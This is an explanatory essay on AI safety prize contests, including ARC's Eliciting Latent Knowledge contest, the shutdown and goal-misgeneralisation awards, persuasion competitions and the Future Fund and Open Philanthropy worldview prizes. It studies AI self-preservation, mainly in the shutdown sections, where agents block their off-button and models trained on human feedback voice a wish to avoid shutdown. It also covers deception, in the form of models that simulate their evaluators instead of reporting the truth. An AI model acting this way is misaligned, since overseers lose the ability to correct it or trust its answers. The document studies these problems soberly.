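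According to Karnofsky, ARC feared that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. A machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience did something like this. After reading for two hours and thinking of two strategies, the engineer decided not to submit them for fear of wasting ARC's time.

Karnofsky entered mainly to understand the problem and what made it hard. He had almost no formal technical education and had never written machine learning code. He spent several hours reading the report, several more looking for counterexamples, and two or three rereading important passages. After 10 to 15 hours, he did not think he was on track for a prize. He finally estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours in total, much of it on walks and somewhat like leisure. At $15,000, his entries would have earned him $500 to $750 an hour.

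Other outsiders should not have expected to do as well as Karnofsky. He had talked about AI safety at length with Christiano and had reviewed a draft of the report, which gives him special thanks. He also warned readers that they would probably find the contest time-consuming, difficult and confusing. ARC paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal across all 197, including those that won nothing. If each had taken 30 hours, that would be around $46 an hour, which is respectable pay for speculative work but far below Karnofsky's rate.

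He said he had understood the report well enough to "nitpick it", which was his goal, but had no solutions he was excited about as progress on alignment. Another entrant reported under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that their ideas had not worked out, but that they had learned the basics of machine learning along the way.

It is hard to say how many researchers ARC gained from the contest, because it does not seem to have published a count of the people it hired or trained as a result. Hilton later joined ARC, but he was already a researcher at OpenAI, so the contest did not discover him. Marks is a better example of new talent, since he was a doctoral student in mathematics at the time and went on to work on alignment at Anthropic. Many of the other winners were already established, including Abram Demski, who had shared a first prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, and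 Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind.

The contest also affected people who won nothing. One entrant, who had just moved to Berkeley when it began, remembered ELK as a main topic of conversation there in January and February 2022, with weekend retreats devoted to it. The entrant invited a friend to come and work on the problem, and the friend stayed in Berkeley to train in technical AI safety and later took a research post at Anthropic. The entrant thought the contest had probably sped up the friend's career considerably, and guessed that at least 100 people, and quite possibly over 500, had engaged with ELK. But the entrant also complained that the report was long and dense and did not explain how ELK fitted into a larger plan for alignment, and accepted that having so many newcomers work on one problem may have reduced independent thinking. These are one person's recollections.

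### Was it the most successful contest?

In his 2025 proposal, *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans*, Peter Gebauer called this prize the most successful AI safety contest so far. To support this, he claimed that it had produced many arguments, objections and distinctions that the organisers had not already considered, even after hundreds of hours of thought. He also argued that ARC must have found the entries valuable, since it paid so much for them.

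Gebauer describes many new ideas, but ARC wrote that "several" of the 197 proposals contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Although both the number and the quality of the entries surprised ARC, most explored approaches it had also considered, and they converged more than it had expected.

His argument from the money is even weaker. ARC had promised $5,000 for any proposal that got past its published counterexamples, even if it had already thought of the idea. The total it paid therefore shows that many people understood the problem well enough to produce such a proposal. The unclaimed $50,000 prize is better evidence of how promising the ideas were. ARC had reserved it for a strategy it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat, and the largest prize it gave was less than half that amount.

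A LessWrong curator who later recommended a new ARC post on ELK looked back on the contest and was not aware that ARC had found any proposed solution "incredibly promising". The curator added that if ARC had, the solution was not new. The curator may have been badly informed, but this agrees with ARC's own account.

Failed entries can still teach a contest's organisers something. When so many people independently arrive at the same few strategies, and each strategy has a counterexample, it becomes less likely that everyone has overlooked an easy solution. In a reply under the results, a member of ARC wrote that after about nine months on the problem they had mostly ruled out a "simple trick", but still gave perhaps a one in three chance of a full solution to the worst case. The member did not attribute this to the entries, but 197 attempts must have added some evidence.

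The contest compares well with the AI Alignment Prize in other ways. It drew nearly five times as many entries as that prize's best round, although people could submit several. It also avoided most of the dispute over whether the prize paid for work that would have happened anyway, since few people had a reason to write down a training strategy for the SmartVault before ARC asked for one. The researchers who entered would presumably have done other useful work instead, but the prize money paid for work that did not already exist. Gebauer's verdict is reasonable if success means getting many capable people to work hard on one problem, but it is much harder to defend if success means producing ideas that moved the problem forward.

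### What happened to the problem

As far as outsiders can tell, the winning entries had little influence on ARC's next steps. ARC later released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. In the paper, ARC looks for a precise way to reason with the presumption that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. None of the six strategies in the table obviously leads to this work. The entries may still have helped ARC rule out other approaches, but that influence would be hard to trace.

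Other researchers studied the problem in experiments much easier than ARC's worst case. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats an experiment by Mallen and Belrose, who trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on prompts without "Bob". The probe could recover the right answer even in the "Bob" prompts, where the model's own answer was wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the probe against known right answers, which nobody can do in the SmartVault.

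One idea that won no prize resembles a method that researchers were still developing in 2026. Some entrants had suggested training the reporter on judgements from a series of increasingly good overseers, each labelled with the overseer's level, and then asking it to answer as an even better overseer would. ARC objected that the model would probably learn how the training judgements had been produced, and would behave badly when asked for a level that had never occurred. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under oversight of varying quality so that, in use, it will answer as if to an ideal evaluator. The paper explains the danger using ARC's distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. The method may not have come from the contest, but ARC's objection suggests an obvious way to test it.

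ARC had advised entrants that better training data would probably not be enough, and that they would need to look inside the model and reward or penalise how it reached its answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represented the model's environment as a diagram of causes and effects, in which some variables are hidden from the developers and so cannot directly affect the feedback the model gets. They showed that no feedback-based training strategy that looks only at the model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct during training. The model may instead learn to predict the evaluation, as the human simulator does. The theorem does not cover strategies that look inside the model, such as Marks's, and it allows a strategy based on behaviour to work some of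 the time. ARC wanted more than a strategy that sometimes works, so an entrant who relied on better feedback alone could have won $5,000 for forcing a new counterexample, but could not have solved the problem.

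## Short contests and contests for newcomers

ARC expected entrants to read a long technical report before writing anything. In November 2022, a new project called AI Alignment Awards opened two contests that asked for only a 500-word entry. It described people who had never done alignment research as its "main target audience". Earlier that year, a competition for arguments about the importance of AI safety had accepted single-sentence entries. Weekend research sprints also aim at beginners and give them two or three days to finish a small project.

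### Two open problems in 500 words

One of the two contests was about goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, if a video game always puts a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, an agent may learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin. Nobody will notice until someone moves the coin and the agent still jumps over every obstacle but goes to the wrong place. The organisers asked for ways to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, and for new examples of it.

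The other contest was about the shutdown problem. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. The organisers asked how to build an AI that would let people shut it down. Anyone who proposed a solution had to explain how it dealt with the difficulties Nate Soares and colleagues described in a 2015 paper, and how it might fail. But entrants could instead define the problem more precisely, point out a new difficulty, or "suggest other ways to make progress", so almost any relevant work was eligible.

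The organisers wanted to find promising researchers, make the two problems better known, and make some progress on them. They did not expect a newcomer to solve either one. They wrote that at worst the contests could be distracting and confusing. One reader liked the idea but expected little from it, because contests might be a poor way to solve such hard problems.

Newcomers were the main audience, but they had to compete with any professionals who entered. When a reader asked whether people already working full time on alignment should stay out, the organisers encouraged them to enter. The organisers also accepted work that entrants planned to submit to machine learning conferences.

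The organisers sensibly chose a short format so that people could get feedback on an idea before spending weeks on proofs or experiments. They planned to ask for longer versions of promising entries later. But the contest's home page did not make this clear. A researcher who had written several papers on corrigibility (an AI's openness to correction, including shutdown) took it for an essay contest, and warned that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers. After the organisers explained the later stages, he found the contest less strange and more useful, and advised them to put the explanation on the home page.

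### Rules that contradicted each other

Another reader compared the website with the official rules and found that they disagreed on several things an entrant needs to know.

| Point | Official rules as first posted | What the website or the organisers said |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 1,000 words | Up to 500 words |
| Extra material | No mention | Allowed |
| Deadline | 1 December | 1 March 2023, later moved to 1 May |
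| Entries per person | One for each question | No limit |
| Judges | About 10 students, then about 5 senior researchers | Four named researchers, with junior researchers screening entries if there were many |

The organisers had posted an old version of the rules by mistake. They replaced it and told people to trust the website. The mistake probably did little harm to anyone who read the discussion, but someone who had read only the rules would have thought they had just days left to enter.

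With the extension, the AI Alignment Awards contests stayed open for more than five months, so the complaint that contests are too short applies only to the length of the text they asked for. Neither the long window nor the short format attracted many entries. By comparison, ARC had received 197 proposals in about six weeks for a task that took much more preparation.

### What the contests paid

AI Alignment Awards announced its results in July 2023. It received 118 entries and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000. It also gave honourable mentions of $1,000 each, five according to the announcement's summary but six according to its list of recipients.

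The organisers had advertised prizes of up to $100,000. Their launch post said that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000, with more only for exceptional work, and the results matched this. But they also wrote a short message for readers to forward to students and friends, which offered "up to $100,000 to anyone who can make progress" and left out both of these points. Many of the newcomers they hoped to reach would have seen only that message.

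The organisers seem to have once planned a much larger contest, since the outdated rules allowed up to $500,000 for entries that reached the second round of judging. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $75,000 over 18 months for the shutdown contest, an amount it updated in January 2024. That contest paid $43,000 in final prizes and honourable mentions. Across both contests, prize money averaged about $560 per entry, well under half of what ARC had paid per entry. Roughly one entry in ten won anything, compared with more than a quarter of ARC's.

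### An agent that does not mind when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for an entry on the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved two theorems about why this is hard, then proposed a way around them.

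Suppose an agent cares only about results, and someone will press its shutdown button with a probability of 50% if the agent leaves the button alone. The agent can lower the probability to 10% by blocking the button, or raise it to 90% by pressing the button itself. If it prefers what it can achieve by staying on, it will block the button to make that result more likely. If it prefers what happens after shutdown, it will press the button. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two. But a useful agent has preferences about most things, because it needs them to choose better results over worse ones. Thornley's theorems imply that the more useful the agent is, the more situations there are in which it will interfere with the button.

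Making the agent exactly indifferent between stopping now and stopping later would not help for long, because it would prefer to stop later as soon as that offered slightly more. Thornley suggested a lack of preference that remains when one option improves slightly, which he called a preferential gap. A person who cannot choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician will probably still be unable to choose if the musician's salary rises by $100. Thornley wanted agents to have the same attitude to any two futures in which the button is pressed at different times. They would still prefer better results to worse ones when the button is pressed at the same time in both futures, so they could do useful work. He proposed training an agent by putting it in the same environment many times and rewarding it for choosing evenly between the different stopping times.

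Soares, who judged the entry, liked that Thornley split the problem into separate assumptions and asked which ones an agent could do without. He called the entry "a great start" but wished Thornley had made it "significantly more distilled". This criticism is surprising, since entries to the 500-word contest were already short.

### A small impossibility proof

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two reasonable demands on such an agent conflict. The first, which he called "sane pure bets", is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should choose the one that achieves more of its goal on average. The second, "weak indifference", is that if one action does better than another whether or not shutdown happens, the agent should choose it, even if the two actions differ in how likely they make shutdown. An agent that obeys the second demand will not sacrifice any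 of its goal to change the chance of shutdown.

Snyder's proof uses a choice between four actions. The numbers below are invented, but they show how such a proof works.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Result if shut down | Result if not | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B make shutdown equally likely, and A has the better average, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers A to B. It prefers C to D for the same reason. But B does better than C whether or not shutdown happens, so by weak indifference the agent prefers B to C, and likewise D to A. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, so whichever action it picks, it would rather have picked another.

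The shutdown problem may still be solvable despite this result, but any solution has to give up at least one of the two demands. Soares expected the result to help people check others' proposals, because a critic can ask which of the demands each proposal gives up.

### From entries to papers

Thornley's entry led to a paper in *Philosophical Studies* within a year. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) set out the same problem for decision theorists and proved three theorems about it. He continued working on the proposed solution in later papers, some with several co-authors.

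*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others used the training method on agents that collected coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made the game last longer. The researchers measured how evenly an agent chose between the possible game lengths. With two lengths, an agent scored 1 if it chose each half the time and 0 if it always chose the same one. They also compared the coins it collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

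Thorstad objects that these agents give up a lot for their safety. In one of his examples, an ordinary agent presses the button to gain time and collects both coins on the grid. The agent trained for even choices gains the extra time only about half as often, so it collects fewer coins on average. The loss can grow without limit if the longer game offers more and more coins. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, because it doesn't count what an agent misses by ending early.

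Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows shutdown to be as hard as people fear. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. Thornley's theorem therefore needs further assumptions about what the agent believes and how far it respects people's wishes to support a warning of catastrophe.

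Philosophers are still arguing about Thornley's entry three years later, so it has done better than most contest entries. Snyder's proof has had less influence, at least by one small measure. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites three works by Thornley and none by Snyder.

It is less clear how much of this the contest caused. Thornley wrote in his entry that he intended to keep investigating, so he might have proved those theorems without a prize. Another winning entry, a paper by Ethan Perez and three colleagues, almost certainly would have existed anyway, because it took far more work than a share of its $6,000 prize would justify. The four used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. They found, among other things, that a common form of training from human feedback made models express more desire to avoid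 shutdown. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three.

Several other winners also sent more than 500 words. Thane Ruthenis attached a mathematical framework and Paul de Font-Reaulx a research paper. A beginner who sent one good page was competing against people who had already written a full paper. But the judges rewarded understanding as well as results, which gave newcomers some chance. Ruthenis won $11,000, although John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote that his proposal "isn't particularly promising". Wentworth praised his grasp of a part of the problem that most people understand less well.

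The organisers did not report how many entrants were new to alignment or how many stayed in the field. One entrant commented under the results that the contest was worthwhile because it "forced me to read more on how complex the alignment problem is". Getting entrants to learn about the problem was one of the organisers' aims, and entrants could do so without winning.

### The dispute over the judges

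The website listed four judges: Soares, Wentworth, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge. A reader who worked in a machine learning lab commented on the announcement that the panel would look very strange to people in his field. In a quick search, he had found only one first-author paper by any of the four at the top machine learning conferences, Langosco's paper on goal misgeneralisation. He expected the judges to do a good job, but thought an outsider would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and couldn't find one senior machine learning researcher to take it seriously.

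Sam Bowman agreed. He was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which had a larger panel and partly measurable criteria. He thought a large sum, subjective criteria and judges from one small community would together look "pretty fishy to established researchers". Even if the judging was fair and the entries were good, he expected the damage to the field's reputation to cancel out much of the benefit.

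The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who understood the two problems, and that there were few to choose from. Langosco had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares had led a founding paper on corrigibility. The organisers thought the judges' credentials were good enough, though not outstanding. Several machine learning researchers had looked at the plans before the launch, and none had called the panel extremely weird. The organisers would have preferred measurable criteria, but did not think anyone had defined the problems well enough for that. They also said they had not designed the contests to attract established researchers.

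The critic was unconvinced. He guessed that over 60% of the people in his lab would take the contest as a sign that those worried about alignment knew nothing about machine learning or looked down on ordinary academic science. He had said at the start that his complaint mattered less if machine learning researchers were not the audience, and the organisers had a fair answer on that point. But students considering a new field often ask their supervisors about it, so a panel that puts off senior researchers can put off newcomers too.

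The corrigibility researcher associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and worried about how they would treat more modest proposals. The organisers knew of only "a handful of serious attempts" on the two problems, and he disputed this premise by listing about ten mathematical papers on corrigibility, some of them his own. One group of corrigibility methods changes an agent's rewards so that it loses nothing when someone switches it off. He considered the technical problem mostly solved and wanted entries on how to make companies use the solutions.

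Other readers doubted this. One argued that an AI that can do things no person can would have to search for ways to reach its goals, and that the methods on the list might work only for weaker systems. Another had read part of one of the papers and thought it solved a toy version of the problem, far short of showing how to train a real AI to accept shutdown. A panel that included the corrigibility researcher might well have picked different winners, because he and the judges disagreed about which problem was still open.

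He volunteered to judge, and the organisers, who had also invited suggestions for more judges, asked him to email them. But only Soares, Ngo and Wentworth judged the final round. Langosco, whose machine learning credentials had been the easiest for an outsider to recognise, judged the first round instead, which left the final panel even more open to the criticism than the one the critics had seen.

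The results give the critics some support. Wentworth called de Font-Reaulx's main idea, a structured way to represent how some of a person's values depend on others, "novel-to-me". A reader then pointed out that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had done some work on this, and linked to two of his papers. A judge who knew more computer science might have known about them. The prize money also fits the corrigibility researcher's fear, since the two largest shutdown prizes went to abstract mathematical work. But Perez's experiments also won a prize, as did Elliot Nelson's proposal to make shutdown attractive to an agent that expects people to correct its beliefs and switch it on again. With only seven winners, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

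### Paying for persuasion

In spring 2022, the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 for short arguments that the risk from AI is real and important. *$20k in prizes AI safety arguments competition* asked for paragraphs or for "one-liners" of 25 words or fewer, aimed at policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers. People could enter as often as they liked by posting comments until 27 May. Entries did not have to be original if entrants named the source. The organisers planned to split the money among 20 to 40 winners.

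The contest was very easy to enter. A typical one-liner was "The question is not will humans misuse AI, but how they will do so." One reader had GPT-3, a language model of the time, write nine more.

On LessWrong, a reader objected that the competition paid for arguments designed to convince people rather than to be true, paid for only one side, and explicitly asked for one-liners. The reader accepted that it might be worth running anyway, but wanted such projects to face enough disapproval that nobody would start one lightly. The forum's moderators moved the post off the front page, which they reserve for writing that explains rather than persuades.

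The organisers replied that they would not accept misleading arguments and wanted sound ones that were also effective. They said they were planning outreach, not a debate within the community about whether AI was dangerous. Some defenders said more bluntly that every movement works on its slogans and that there was no time to be fussy.

The rule against misleading arguments answers only part of the objection. A judge can check that each argument is sound, but a collection of sound arguments for one side can still mislead a policymaker who never sees the other. Readers suggested paying for good arguments against worrying about AI, or for refutations of the winning entries. One opponent feared that the two sets of arguments would cancel each other out. Someone else answered that if AI is dangerous, the arguments for that conclusion should be better, so an open contest would favour them. The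 organisers said they might accept both sides and would discuss it, but the collection they eventually published still argued for the importance of AI safety.

Another proposal was to award the prize to the explanation that taught people the most, whether or not they came to agree with it. After hearing an explanation, people would take a multiple-choice test on how someone worried about AI would answer various questions. This would have addressed most of the objection, but writing the test and finding people to take it would have taken more work than reading comments.

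The Center for AI Safety's *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* reported the outcome in August 2022. The organisers received over 800 entries. With help from 29 volunteers, they chose about the best tenth, checked the facts themselves, and released these entries as a spreadsheet for others to use. Many of these entries came from existing work. About 80 winners shared the $20,000, or about $250 each on average.

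The rules promised that the organisers would test the arguments on all three audiences. When a reader asked for a ranking by effectiveness, a team member replied that they did not have enough data to rank the winners accurately. Any tests they had run by then had therefore not shown which arguments worked best. The organisers had also tried sorting the arguments by topic but gave up because too many fitted several topics. A policymaker's adviser would have had to read through about 80 unranked entries to find one worth using. The organisers also asked anyone who wanted to use the arguments for public outreach to consider contacting them first.

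The same post offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for longer explanations of AI safety that a general reader could follow. The Center for AI Safety judged entries as they arrived, and kept awarding prizes after the original funding had to be replaced. Entrants had to draw on several sources, which would not have been possible in 25 words.

### Weekend research sprints

Apart Research has run weekend research sprints, the kind of event that best fits Gebauer's complaint about short contests for beginners. Participants form teams, choose a project on a set theme, and spend the weekend building something small and writing it up. Judges then comment on the projects and award modest prizes.

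Holden Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on the ELK contest without finding a solution that excited him. An energetic participant can fit about that much work into a long weekend. That is enough time to repeat a published experiment on another model, or to write up an idea the participant already has, as Alexander Turner did for the AI Alignment Prize. Participants can rarely find a new idea and check that nobody else has had it in so few hours.

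A sprint can still be useful to beginners. In one weekend they can find out whether they like the work, and they may meet someone to continue it with. They also leave with a finished project to show a mentor or an employer, who can learn more from it than from an application form. A series of small events is also closer than a $100,000 contest to the gradual rewards that Vladimir Slepnev wanted for beginners. Participants who lose have spent only a weekend, so small prizes are appropriate, and participants have little reason to hold back work in the hope of winning.

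The useful measure of success for an event like this is how many participants go on to do research they would not otherwise have done. Counts of papers and jobs measure this only roughly, because someone who gives up a weekend to work on AI safety is already unusually interested and might have entered the field anyway. When a sprint has more suitable applicants than places, an organiser could get a better estimate by choosing among them at random and asking all of them a year later what they are doing.

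## Contests to change a funder's mind: the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could show that it was badly wrong about AI. The fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and aimed to spend as much as $1 billion that year. FTX collapsed seven weeks after the offer, ending the contest. Open Philanthropy then ran a much smaller contest on nearly the same questions and awarded every prize it had promised.

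### Paying to move a probability

Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, said they were offering so much prize money because better answers could change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and because they wanted a "bold and decisive" test of prizes as a way of giving money away. They published their probabilities for three claims and the amounts they would pay anyone whose analysis shifted those probabilities far enough.

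| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone will develop AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone will develop AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

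The fund also offered prizes of $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of these claims, or the standard critique of the fund's position. If nobody won a larger prize, the fund promised at least $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to at least three more, a total of at least $195,000. Entrants had three months, until 23 December.

The probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund and described them as the odds at which he would bet either way. One reader thought it odd to offer such large sums for changing one person's views, and others said they did not know how to change them. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, had started writing a case for a higher risk but couldn't tell whether it addressed the points Beckstead was most unsure about. The blogger nostalgebraist noted that Open Philanthropy had already paid experts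 to review the reports Beckstead relied on, and that several reviews were critical. Until the fund explained why those reviews had not changed its views, a sceptical expert had little reason to expect a new essay to do better. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that he had published a response to each review and that the reviews were more favourable than nostalgebraist's quotations suggested.

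The fund had said it might be right about AI in general but focusing on the wrong part of the problem. Several readers pointed out that an essay showing this could not win any of the large prizes, because it would not change any of the three probabilities. Michael Dickens gave the example of an essay that convinced the fund that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as it had thought. He said such an essay would affect the fund's spending about as much as one that lowered its estimate of the risk from 15% to 1.5%, and would probably be easier to write. Beckstead replied that the fund had wanted to start with something fairly straightforward to explain and judge.

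The thresholds caused a further dispute. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted the fund to pay in proportion to how far each entry moved it, because two essays might together push a probability over a threshold that neither could reach alone. The fund had reserved the right to give partial credit in such a case, but did not promise to. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small changes of mind are worth much less than their size suggests. For example, a funder might think AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and divide its money equally between preparing for the two. An essay that moves the funder to 51% and 49% shifts 1% of its money, and that money then does about 1% more good. An essay that moves the funder by ten points shifts 10% of its money, which then does about 10% more good. The second essay is worth roughly a hundred times as much, although it changed the probability only ten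 times as much.

Sempere accepted that large shifts could be worth much more to the fund, but thought it should not simply pay for what it valued. An entrant who knows facts on both sides has a reason to publish only one side, since the rest would move the probability back from the threshold. His objection is a good one, because the fund wanted to learn the truth but its largest prizes rewarded one-sided arguments.

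### Seven weeks to insolvency

The organisers had considered the risk that the fund would fail entrants, mainly by not giving them a fair hearing. They admitted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk might be reluctant to conclude that the spending was a mistake. So they had a company, Good Judgment, choose a panel of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) to read some entries independently. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000.

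Entrants had much less protection if the terms changed. The fund could alter the rules during the first two weeks, and it did not promise to read every entry or explain its decisions. Entrants could not appeal, and they agreed that FTX's philanthropic arm would not be liable for any damages. The terms also included no provision for setting aside the prize money.

On Thursday 10 November, the fund's whole team resigned. They wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to (quoted in Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). An entrant asked under the contest announcement whether anyone would still evaluate the essays. Beckstead, now writing in a personal capacity, added a note that the prizes were "very unlikely" to be paid and that he was very sad about the disruption to contestants.

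The collapse also hurt people with grants. *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*, a press article published afterward, cited one unnamed person's estimate that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, found that some researchers had not received money they were promised and others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. A researcher whose grant falls through can at least stop work, but an essayist who had been writing since September had already done much of the work and had no claim to payment.

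Millions of dollars in grants had come from an FTX subsidiary that was now bankrupt, so its creditors might demand the money back. If the prizes had come from the same source, even an early winner could have been paid $500,000 and then faced a claim for it. An organiser can reduce the risk of non-payment by depositing the prize money with a third party before the contest opens, but this would not fully protect winners if the donor had no right to give the money away.

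Entrants could hardly have foreseen this, and nobody would expect them to audit the sponsor before writing an essay. Months earlier, MITRE and Our World in Data had noticed warning signs in their dealings with Bankman-Fried's philanthropy and had not gone ahead, but neither would say what the signs were.

The contest produced work before it ended. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists posts by Katja Grace, Steven Byrnes, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak with Ben Edelman. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page includes an essay by T. D. Pilditch, estimated to take 47 minutes to read, which appeared nine days before the team resigned. One entrant had a grant to work part-time on AI safety, but wrote the essay in time that would otherwise have gone to unrelated business. The entrant thought it "extremely unlikely" that the essay would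 have existed without the prize or some other payment. The fund therefore got some additional work by promising money it never paid, but a funder could not repeat this.

### Open Philanthropy's replacement

Eleven days after the resignations, Schukraft (2022) told entrants in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) would hold its own contest. He did not yet have a deadline or a prize amount, but wanted to reassure people who had already put time into essays. In early December he confirmed that anything first published since 23 September, the day of the Future Fund's announcement, would be eligible.

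That was an unusually good way to treat stranded entrants, and some of them seem to have benefited. Within three hours of the Future Fund's announcement, a user named zdgroff was looking for someone to help gather historical comparisons for AI takeover and extinction. Zach Freitas-Groff later won one of Open Philanthropy's second prizes for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover: Some Reference Class-Based Priors*. Basil Halperin, who later shared a first prize, was among those who asked in November whether recent work would count.

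*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set out the final rules on 10 March. Entrants could answer either the question on AGI by January 2043 or one on the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if someone develops AGI by 2070. Newcomers had less than twelve weeks to prepare an entry, while people who had started one for the Future Fund had more than eight months. The prizes totalled $225,000, which was less than half of one $500,000 Future Fund prize but slightly more than the minimum the Future Fund had guaranteed.

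Open Philanthropy dropped the thresholds. A panel of its staff would instead judge each essay by how much it informed their thinking. An essay could do this by changing a judge's best estimate, changing how the judge spread probability over the possible outcomes, or clarifying a concept well enough to show what research was needed next. Two thirds of the marks were for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third for conceptual clarity.

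Thresholds would have been difficult to apply anyway, because the judges disagreed so much. Their probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same range as between the Future Fund's two thresholds for that question. Their probabilities for catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which was wider than the range between the fund's thresholds. Some of the judges' estimates were therefore already as far apart as a change in Beckstead's estimate for which the fund had been willing to pay half a million dollars.

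Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not target any one person's beliefs. It said only that the judges came from its global health team and its team for long-term risks, and that its published work on AI broadly represented their views. Anonymity made the judges harder to flatter, but it also left entrants with the difficulty Habryka had described, because they could read Open Philanthropy's reports but could not find out which parts a particular judge doubted.

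A first panel checked that each essay was a serious attempt, without seeing the authors' names. The judges then chose at least 24 finalists and picked the six winners from among them. Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions, so fewer than one in twenty won anything, compared with more than one in four in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest. The prize money averaged about $1,670 per submission, somewhat more than in that contest, but it went to far fewer people.

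### Two first prizes

The economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for *AGI and the EMH*. The paper turns a question about AI into one about interest rates by using the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the theory that market prices already reflect what investors can know.

People save partly because they expect to need the money later. If they expected AI to make them far richer within a few decades, they would have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow and spend now. If they expected AI to kill everyone, they would also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

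impatience + yearly risk of death + (dislike of uneven spending × expected growth).

Suppose that impatience adds 1% to the interest rate and each point of expected growth adds another point. With growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30% a year, the rate rises to 31%. If they expect growth to stay at 2% but see a 5% chance each year that everyone will die, it rises to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show why the argument works for both safe and unsafe AI. Long-term interest rates did not rise like this, so either the markets were badly wrong or transformative AI was not close.

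The essay offered a test that does not depend on the opinions of AI researchers and in which people lose money if they are wrong. Readers of the results disagreed about how much it showed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize and had published a rebuttal of the essay, was confused that the judges still rated it so highly. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious that investors were not expecting AGI, and wondered what the judges had learned. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay because many people with a lot of money at stake were acting as if AGI was far off, which he thought was evidence even if they might be mistaken.

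Matthew Barnett made the most damaging objection. He thought it useful to check even obvious beliefs against precise predictions, but he doubted the prediction that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. News of transformative AI might make people want to invest more, because they hoped to live much longer or feared being left behind by those who owned the AI. The extra saving would push interest rates down. If Barnett is right, rates could be low even if the market expects transformative AI, so low rates don't show that either the market is wrong or transformative AI is far off.

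Quintin Pope won the other first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas, but whatever kept it safe will not extend to them. People who expect this often point to humans, whose abilities grew slowly for a very long time and then quickly surpassed every other animal's.

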